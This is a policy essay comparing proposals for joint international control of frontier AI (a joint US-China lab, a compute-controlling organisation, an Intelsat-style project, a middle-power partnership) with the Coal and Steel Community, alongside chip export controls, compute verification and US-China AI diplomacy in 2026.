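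Suppose two states divide something worth 100 points in proportion to each one's chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 points by fighting. A state with a 40 per cent chance stays at peace because peace gives it 40 points and attacking gives it only 20 (40 minus the 20 lost by fighting). Now suppose its rival's AI will soon cut that chance to 10 per cent. The state would attack now, because peace would soon give it only 10 points. If its chance were going to fall only to 35 per cent, it would wait. In this example, the state attacks only if it expects its share to fall by more than the 20 points it would lose by fighting.

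The state leading in AI could promise to keep dividing things as before, but once its lead was decisive, nobody could make it keep the promise. Shared ownership would prevent such a lead. If both states get the same AI at the same time, the weaker state's chance of winning a war stays near 40 per cent, and it has no reason to attack.

The argument assumes that the trailing government sees the shift coming, believes it will be large and lasting, and thinks an attack could stop it. Governments have tolerated a rival's growth before. The Soviet Union did not attack when West Germany rearmed, although Tito had predicted it would. But Goldstein and Salib are worried about an AI lead that would leave China or the United States defenceless, which a dozen German divisions could not have done to the Soviet Union.

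### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They predict that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an overwhelming advantage. Before it comes to open war, they expect each to threaten to sabotage the other's project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If both governments believe the threat, neither gains much by racing ahead.

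*Refining MAIM*, a paper from the American research institute MIRI, criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for not defining precisely which projects would justify sabotage. Hendrycks has since given the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. A foreign government would still have to tell such a project from ordinary commercial work, much as a French official in the 1950s would have had to tell rearmament from a building boom. A government that guessed wrong might attack a harmless data centre.

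Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so governments should work on stabilising measures. That is a reasonable answer if the threats are inevitable, but it leaves open whether sabotage would stay limited. Goldstein and Salib call that question hotly contested and look for an arrangement in which neither side would need to make the threat.

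### What the proposals take from coal and steel

Four proposals would have countries develop advanced AI together, but only one, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy of 2026, uses the Community as a model. Goldstein and Salib's reasoning is the closest to Schuman's, since they want two rivals to share what each fears the other having, but they never mention coal and steel. The other two proposals are modeled on different international projects and have different aims.

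| Proposal | Members | What they would share | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | The United States and China | Researchers, knowledge, public money and the resulting AI | None; arms control serves as a contrast |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | Any willing country, ideally including the United States and China | Most of the world's most powerful AI chips, and the AI built with them | The European Coal and Steel Community |
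| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and some allies, then anyone who buys a share | Money, data centres and ownership of the AI | Intelsat, an international satellite organisation |
| Oxford Blueprint | Middle powers, without the United States or China | Chips, researchers and data | Projects such as the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus |

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

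Goldstein and Salib first consider disarmament, as in the New START treaty, in which the United States and Russia agreed to halve their strategic missile launchers. They think neither government would agree to give up frontier AI, because it would also lose the medicines, inventions and wealth that AI might bring, whereas building fewer missiles frees money for schools and hospitals. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) likewise find traditional arms control ill-suited to AI. One alternative they propose is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses, which the High Authority could not do with steel.

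AI is easier to share than steel. A ton of steel that goes to a French factory cannot also go to a German one, but a trained AI model is a set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with a copy has the model. The leader could therefore let its rival catch up by giving it a copy, which costs almost nothing to make. The difficulty is trust, because a government could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

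Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that would be the best in the world. It would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, under a name such as "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investments into it, and it would offer the highest pay. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version to suit each country's politics and values. Because neither government would have to rush, the laboratory could spend more effort on keeping its systems under control.

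The two countries would also split roughly equally their inference compute, meaning the chips and data centres that run finished AI models. Goldstein and Salib include this because a country would gain little from having the same model as its rival if it could run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival could run.

The Oxford proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), estimates that in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and China had 231,000, counting both training and inference. An equal split would give each country 655,000, so the United States would have to give up about 39 per cent of its computing power, and China's would almost triple. The two governments could soften this by sending China a larger share of new chips instead of moving old ones, but then China would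 stay behind for years. The coal and steel pool never required anything comparable of France or Germany.

The main objection to the joint laboratory is that a government could still run a better one in secret. Goldstein and Salib reply that both countries can be sure of being at the frontier as long as the joint laboratory is, and that it should stay there because it would have the best researchers and the most compute. This would protect each side from a small secret project, but less well from a large one, which could start from everything the joint laboratory had learned and add its own improvements. Each country would also have its half of the inference compute at home, and much of that hardware can train models too. The plan therefore needs some way of checking what each country does with its chips.

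Goldstein and Salib don't say who would run the laboratory, how the two governments would settle disagreements, or what would happen if one broke the rules. They argue that neither superpower could dominate the other, but the two together could dominate everyone else. They also treat equal access as preserving the balance of power, though a country with more factories and a larger army might get more military use out of the same model.

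### The Multi-Sovereign strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy similarly criticises schemes that only equalise access to AI. It argues that two countries with equally good systems would still compete to automate their industries and armed forces, and that whichever removed human oversight fastest would pull ahead. The strategy would therefore control how countries use AI as well as who has it.

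One proposal is a new International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the compute for frontier AI in one or a few monitored sites. No one could do AI research above a set level of computing power anywhere else. The organisation would develop AI systems it considered safe, share the technologies those systems produced with its members, and monitor everything the systems did in the outside world. Members would run the systems on chips that the organisation tracked. As conditions became safer, members would regain control of more compute, under quotas based partly on population and need.

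The author models the organisation's first constitution on the Community's. An executive like the High Authority, appointed by the member states for fixed terms, would have broad powers to act quickly. National governments would check its power, and a parliament could dismiss it. A large enough minority of members could also impose a pause in AI development against the executive's wishes, which the author compares to the Council of Ministers' hold over the High Authority. The comparison is only partly right, because in 1959 half the members used the Council to stop the High Authority from limiting coal output, whereas here a minority could force the executive to pause development.

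The organisation would respond to violations in stages, first withholding its best models, then all advanced models, and finally compute. Members could also act without it. About 30 per cent of them, or more if the founders chose a higher threshold, could together switch off a dangerous project remotely. In an extreme case, a single state could use force against a computing site, even one belonging to the organisation. This last resort is meant as a safeguard in case someone captures the organisation itself.

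These powers go far beyond the High Authority's power to fine. The new organisation would hold the chips and could withhold them, so it would come much closer to denial. According to the strategy, the Community's structure allowed it to integrate key industries rapidly, but its members went on building up their national steel industries for decades.

One objection is that a body controlling most of the world's advanced compute could become a tyranny. The author replies that without it, competition would concentrate power anyway, in a few companies or governments that nobody outside could check. The organisation could use its own advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences, and its members would keep the means to shut it down. But with a shutdown threshold of 30 per cent, a bloc of countries could threaten to switch off everyone's AI to get its way on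 another issue. A higher threshold would make such threats harder, but would also make it harder to stop a project that a large bloc wanted to protect.

Another objection is that threatening countries to get them to join could start the war that the strategy is supposed to prevent. The author wants France, Britain and other European states to start a coalition and announce in advance, in deliberately ambiguous terms, that they might intervene against countries developing very advanced AI outside a common framework. The idea draws on *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues for using strategic pressure to overcome barriers to mutual benefit rather than to force concessions. The proposal's author answers that any pressure would build up gradually, come with an offer of membership, and reach the use of force only after milder measures had failed, but admits to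 being unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. Schuman's plan carried no threat of force, though the Americans put heavy pressure on the Germans over the Ruhr during the treaty talks.

The coal and steel treaty has been cited as evidence that an agreement on joint control of AI need not take a decade. The six governments signed it eleven months after Schuman's declaration, and the Community was at work about fifteen months later. But the treaty did not cover their armies. Given AI's military importance, the proposed European army is a closer comparison, and the French Assembly rejected it almost four years after Pleven proposed it.

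### Intelsat for AGI

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes that a coalition led by the United States build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. His proposal starts from what the United States might accept. He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving one project a monopoly while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

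MacAskill's model is Intelsat, which Western governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. They began with interim agreements among a small group, then negotiated permanent ones that took effect in 1973. MacAskill proposes the same sequence, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But Intelsat later lost its shared monopoly. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, it faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and was privatised in 2001. To avoid similar competition, MacAskill would have members stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

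The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus countries that chipmakers depend on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other governments and companies could buy shares. MacAskill would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make China more likely to join.

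Voting power would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. With the nine founders named above, any four could block a major decision.

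The founders' separate consent matters a great deal because companies could own shares but not vote them. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on offer, the United States would have at least 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. MacAskill's draft treaty requires only two-thirds of votes for major decisions and omits the founders' consent, so the United States could in principle decide everything alone. By contrast, neither France nor Germany could win a vote in the Community's Council without support from others.

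MacAskill's main protection against an American takeover is technical. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to off-switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, give each founder a part, and unlock them only when two-thirds of the founders agreed. A Community member that seized its steelworks would have had working furnaces, but a government that seized these data centres might find the chips disabled and the model unreadable. The protection would be weaker if that government had secretly copied the weights while the model was running, or had enough other chips. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches, and suggests instead that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips.

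MacAskill thinks the United States might join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment, which gives them some of the leverage that the Ruhr had over French steelmakers. He argues that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions.

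Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the possibility that, if AI progress suddenly became very fast, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. MacAskill responds mainly by comparing a joint project with the alternatives. An American government project could gain the same power with fewer checks, so he prefers one in which other countries have votes and switches. His case is weaker against well-regulated private companies, and he accepts that a single project could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. He has become more hesitant about the proposal since first writing it, because he now thinks it more likely that a burst of AI progress driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI systems do what people intend.

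Others object that a project with many members would spread dangerous technology. A reply in the comments on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* accepts that Intelsat shared all its technical information, but says an AI project could share much less and require its members to meet strict security standards. Member countries would also have less reason to build their own frontier AI.

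China's absence is a bigger problem for anyone who wants joint ownership to prevent war. MacAskill would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project was decisively ahead and could slow down at dangerous moments. If China were outside the project, this would be the decisive lead that Goldstein and Salib expect to provoke an attack. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But China would have to trust that commitment after giving up the means to enforce it. MacAskill lists racing or conflict as a possible result of leaving China out, yet he judges a project under the United Nations less feasible and too vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

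### The Oxford Blueprint

Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want middle powers to build frontier AI together so that they depend less on the United States and China. They are not trying to reconcile those two. In their view, a country that cannot build its own frontier AI has two bad options. If it relies on foreign systems, the supplier can copy its data, cut off its service or keep the best models for itself. If it avoids them, its economy and armed forces fall behind.

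The members would pool compute, researchers and data in a few core facilities, fewer than there are member countries. Each member would contribute money, computing time or staff. Licences to use the models could go to all members or depend on how much each contributed. Governments would oversee the project, and appointed managers would run it with enough independence to act quickly. This resembles the division between the Council and the High Authority, but Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, Airbus, the fusion project ITER, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project, not the Coal and Steel Community. They propose no penalties for a member that breaks the rules. Because the project is voluntary and its members are already friendly, a member that left would mostly lose access to what the others built.

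Cost is a serious obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about 0.5 billion dollars in 2025 to 6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster of chips from 3 billion to 20.6 billion. The European Union had committed more than 20 billion euros to AI infrastructure, roughly enough for one such cluster, while leading companies may build several in a year. Abecassis and colleagues also report that the head of Anthropic, an American AI company, expected training runs of 5 to 10 billion dollars by 2026, so their projection may be too low. But they argue that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier while spending less, and that the partnership could bet on new methods instead of matching American spending.

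They are also optimistic about attracting researchers. Of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes anyone who grew up in Europe or India and now works in California, and it doesn't show how many would move back.

A cheaper alternative is to wait for companies to publish the weights of good models, as they often do, and copy them. Abecassis and colleagues accept that on some capabilities these open models were only about three months behind the best closed ones. They answer that licences can forbid military use, and that governments will probably stop companies from publishing models once the models become dangerous enough. Countries that stay behind would also lose income to those in front, and the gap could widen quickly once AI does much of the work of improving AI. This is a good argument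 for having some independent capacity, but it doesn't show that the partnership could keep up with the frontier.

The Blueprint would add another developer of advanced AI, whereas the other three proposals would put the most advanced AI under a single authority. Adding a developer should make it harder for one government or company to control the technology, and Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would push its competitors to behave better in order to attract researchers. But the United States and China would still be in a race, and any reason for the loser to attack would remain.

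The partnership would also depend at first on one of those two countries, because its plans assume continued access to American companies' chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that a country relying on foreign models and computing services may keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control. In late June 2026, the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led programme for securing AI supply chains, after initial opposition from France.

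## Where the coal and steel case fits AI and where it does not

Frontier AI depends on chips much as steelmaking depended on coke. The chips are costly and few firms can make them, so a country without its own has to buy from a supplier that may refuse. An authority over AI would therefore probably start with compute, as Schuman started with coal and steel. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because large training runs need buildings and a lot of power, suppliers can withhold advanced chips, and the number of calculations used in training is a rough measure of what a model can do.

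### Withholding chips

Ownership of compute is far more concentrated than steel production was in the Community. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. West Germany, the Community's largest producer, made 38 per cent of the Community's steel in 1952. But the dataset behind the estimate, *AI Chip Owners*, tracks who owns the chips, not who uses them. Most developers of frontier AI do not own the chips they use, so an authority would have to check users as well as owners.

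Withholding steel could not have stopped a country from rearming, because weapons took such a small share of it. Chips raise the same difficulty if the limit on AI is strict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. If an H100 chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second during training, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, a thousand H100s would reach that limit in 29 days. The Oxford Blueprint counted the equivalent of 231,000 H100s in China in October 2025, so the limit would fail if half of one per cent of those chips escaped control.

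A looser limit would be easier to enforce, because a training run a hundred times larger would need 100,000 chips for the same 29 days, and a government could hardly divert that many unnoticed. Scher and colleagues chose a strict limit because nobody knows how large a run would be dangerous.

Any fixed limit on compute also weakens as methods improve. If, hypothetically, developers needed only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, then after three years a model trained just below the limit would match one that had originally needed 27 times as much. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms too. In steel, by contrast, the High Authority paid for research into smelting with less coke.

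Withholding chips does less to keep a finished model from a rival, because a rival that steals the weights needs only enough chips to run them. A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models this way, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026).

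The United States has tried to deny China advanced AI chips since October 2022, when it restricted their sale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of the country's compute. China is also making more of its own chips. The Chinese company Huawei has overtaken the American chip designer Nvidia as the country's main source of AI compute, measured by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

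Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in making chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the American lead in AI models at months rather than years. If both are right, a long lead in chips has given the United States only a short lead in AI.

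Data centres stand on national soil, as mines and mills did, and a government could seize them. Engineers have proposed a remedy that had no equivalent in steel. Thousands of tiny circuits spread across each chip would check for a valid licence and stop the chip when the licence expired, so the chips in a seized data centre would soon stop working. According to Ansari, ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100 chip.

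But nobody has shown a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of eighteen months to four years for developing such controls, and another four years for chips that carry them to become common. Counting from April 2026, those chips would become common between late 2031 and spring 2034. Huawei's chips would have the controls only if China agreed.

### What inspectors could verify in 2026

Inspectors could find large data centres more easily than they could learn what happened inside them. The table gives Ansari's assessment of the main methods.

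| Method | What it can show | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips each customer used, and for how long | Chips that companies or governments run for themselves | Usable now |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job is probably AI training | No systematic tests against users who disguise their work | Usable now where the provider cooperates |
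| Power meters and infrared images | Large data centres, including undeclared ones | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation | Usable now for rough checks |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is renting compute | Customers can split their work among providers | Needs some further work |
| Meters inside the chips | How many calculations each chip has done | No working prototype | Needs years of research |

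Governments rely mostly on what developers tell them. European Union law places extra duties on developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check how many calculations a developer had used.

In tests, software for classifying computing jobs identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose that inspectors run it on 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are secret training runs, and that it misclassifies 5 per cent of the secret runs and 5 per cent of the innocent jobs. It would catch nine or ten of the secret runs but also flag about fifty innocent jobs, so five out of six alarms would be false. The software would still help, because inspectors could investigate about sixty jobs instead of a thousand. However, a government that was cheating would try to disguise its runs,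 and the software would probably miss more of them.

The High Authority could count steel but could not trace it to buyers, and AI inspectors would have a similar problem. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without something like identity checks on customers. Even the amount of compute China has is uncertain, since Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggled chips is larger than the Oxford Blueprint's count for the whole country.

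### When the warning lasts hours

Country B can get no more warning than the time country A needs to prepare, and for AI that time depends on what A still lacks. Suppose inspectors report at the end of each month and A starts preparing on the first. If A needs eighteen months to build a data centre, B has seventeen months left after the first report. If A already has the data centre and needs four months to train a model, B has three months left.

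Now suppose A has the data centre and only has to copy a finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in two hours and 13 minutes. A monthly report would come far too late, and even an alarm when copying began would give B little more than two hours to stop it. A would need more time, perhaps months, to put the model to military use, but inspectors who monitored only chips and power might see little change at the data centre.

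Detection is therefore most useful while a country is still building its data centres, and both the United States and China already have large ones. Joint control could give B the same model, as Goldstein and Salib propose, so that B would have less to fear from a copy. But A might secretly improve its version. A better training method can be just an idea in a researcher's head, which power meters can't detect, so Scher and colleagues include interviews and whistleblowers among their checks.

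Reliable figures could still be valuable in ordinary times. If the American government could confirm that no very large training run was under way in China, it would have less reason to rush its own, and checks in America would give the Chinese government the same benefit. Ansari thinks such checks do not require tamper-proof chips. It may be enough that tampering leaves visible signs, as in nuclear inspection.

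### Dependence that both sides want to end

The United States and China each control something the other's AI industry needs. China has bought American-designed chips, while American manufacturers use Chinese rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and electronics. Each government has restricted exports to the other, but both had partly relaxed these controls by their May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The United States had eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November.

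Neither China nor the United States wants to stay dependent on the other. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build up its own supply. That same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the United States wanted only to "de-risk", not to cut its economic ties with China.

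Each country has less to lose from a break as it finds substitutes, just as France had less to lose once its steelmakers could buy American coking coal. Trade also restrains a government only if it expects the trade to continue. The United States and China extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The coal and steel treaty ran for fifty years, long enough for a firm to build a mill and pay it off.

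The most persuasive part of Schuman's plan was its guarantee of supply, which a common authority over AI could in principle also offer. Chinese developers would get advanced chips on the same terms as American ones, and American factories would get rare earths on the same terms as Chinese ones. But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American negotiators kept export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject China most wanted to reopen, out of the AI talks in September 2026. In the coal and steel case, this would have meant Germany offering to discuss steel with France but not coke.

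Dependence can also become a reason for conquest, as it did for the German steelmakers who wanted to keep Briey. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and China claims the island. The Briey mines were still useful to an occupier, but Taiwan's chip factories need foreign machines, materials and engineers, and might not run again after an invasion.

### No power above the two rivals

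The United States could press the Germans to accept the coal and steel pool, and its troops in Germany offered protection if the pool failed. No outside country could pressure or protect the United States and China in this way. Nuclear weapons partly make up for this, because each country can protect itself by threatening to retaliate. But supporters of joint control fear that a decisive lead in AI would let one country disarm the other, and the threat of retaliation might not prevent that.

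West Germany also gained equality with France by joining the pool. But the United States and China are already sovereign great powers, so a joint authority over AI could only reduce their freedom of action.

In 1950 France traded its failing controls on German steel for a share in a common authority. The United States is now in a similar position in one respect, because its controls on China's access to compute leak and Huawei's growth weakens them further. According to CSIS, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was among those who argued that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency. If officials in Washington came to agree, they would have a reason to trade the controls for inspection rights while China still wanted the chips. Bessent drew the opposite conclusion in November, saying that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American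 laboratories to keep their lead. Unlike the French ministers, who expected German industry to outgrow their own, he expects the United States to stay ahead.

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent than coal and steel for joint control between two great powers. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, but wanted inspections and controls in place before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. The two never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Two powers negotiating over AI would also have to settle whether the leader gives up its advantage before or after the other side opens itself to inspection.

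### Whether fear of AI could replace the common threat

Supporters of joint control can reply that the United States and China already share the threat of AI that nobody can control. Scher and colleagues warn that a superintelligence could cause human extinction, and write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. A government that believed this would have at least as strong a reason to cooperate as France and West Germany had in 1950.

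The leaders of both countries have used similar language. According to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), a Chinese state account of their September meeting in Washington, Xi Jinping said the two sides should keep AI under human control, and Donald Trump called it a technology that bears on the future of humanity.

The United States and China reached a modest agreement to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). As of mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel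 or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel could improve detection a little, but only if a government chose to report its own incidents. The High Authority, by contrast, could demand figures from a steelworks and fine it for refusing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Xi and President Biden had already affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their declaration was not a formal agreement (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected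 global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

Fear of AI is also a weaker basis for cooperation than fear of the Soviet Union was. The Soviet threat came from outside the pool, so France gained something when German industry grew stronger. An uncontrollable AI would probably come from an American or Chinese laboratory, so each country's progress could increase the danger to the other. A frightened government might accept joint control, but it might also race to build a safer system first, or sabotage its rival's data centres.

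AI in the hands of terrorists or criminals is more like the Soviet threat, because it endangers both governments from outside. Berkman Klein Center's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026) quotes Mark Esposito, who writes that the two countries share an interest in keeping non-state actors from releasing dangerous models. He is less sure that this will lead to verifiable treaties. Governments can work toward this goal through warnings and security standards without sharing their best AI. They also have reason to keep some abilities secret, since Axios reports that both are testing frontier models for cyberattacks, potentially against each other.

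A serious AI accident could change American and Chinese priorities, as the Korean War changed American priorities in Europe. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and want a text ready in case that changes. But the Korean War gave the Western allies an obvious common enemy, whereas the United States and China might blame each other for an AI accident.

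### Joint control among allies

The political conditions of 1950 fit a pool among American allies much better than one between the United States and China.

| | France and West Germany, 1950 | The United States and its allies, 2026 | The United States and China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rival | The Soviet Union | China | No other state |
| Protector | The United States, outside the pool | The United States, inside the group | None |
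| Ability to fight each other | West Germany had no army | Yes, but they are allies | Yes, with nuclear weapons |
| Binding common rules | Proposed, and in force from 1952 | None under Pax Silica | None for AI |

The Pax Silica programme is the nearest thing to such a pool. The United States launched it in December 2025 with countries including Japan, South Korea and Britain, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The EU joined in June 2026, when an American official expected the group to have 24 members by the end of that week, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that draws on Western reports. The article also notes that the group's declaration is not legally binding and repeats a French charge that the programme was an attempt to "colonize Europe".

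In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, which it wanted members to endorse in San Francisco on the 15th. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and to the risk of losing their freedom to regulate. They also disagreed with Washington over the term "superintelligence".

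In 1950 France offered to bind itself as well as Germany, but Pax Silica does not require the United States, its strongest member, to supply chips to the other members or let them inspect American companies. A European government that gave up some of its freedom to regulate would get no comparable power over American AI in return.

Europe has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that manufacturers need for the most advanced chips. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* treats these machines as a bottleneck in the supply chain, but adds that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy weakens its position. Bosticco (2026), in *Why the United States Needs Europe*, argues that Washington should offer its allies a stake in building new technology instead of exploiting their dependence. MacAskill's proposal would go further by giving allies votes and off-switches.

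Wider groups of countries have agreed on less. In February 2026 the United States, China and 84 other countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in favour of secure and trustworthy AI, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency published on 9 November, is more specific. Its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. This could help with detection, because governments that test models in different ways cannot easily compare the results. But a declaration gives no one the power to fine a developer who hides a dangerous result.

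An allied pool with real powers could decide who gets chips and protect smaller members from a sudden loss of supply. It would not make war with China less likely, just as the Community did not reconcile its members with the Soviet Union. If the pool moved far ahead of China, it could provoke China, as MacAskill's project might. The members could invite China to join later, but by then China might have little left to bargain with.
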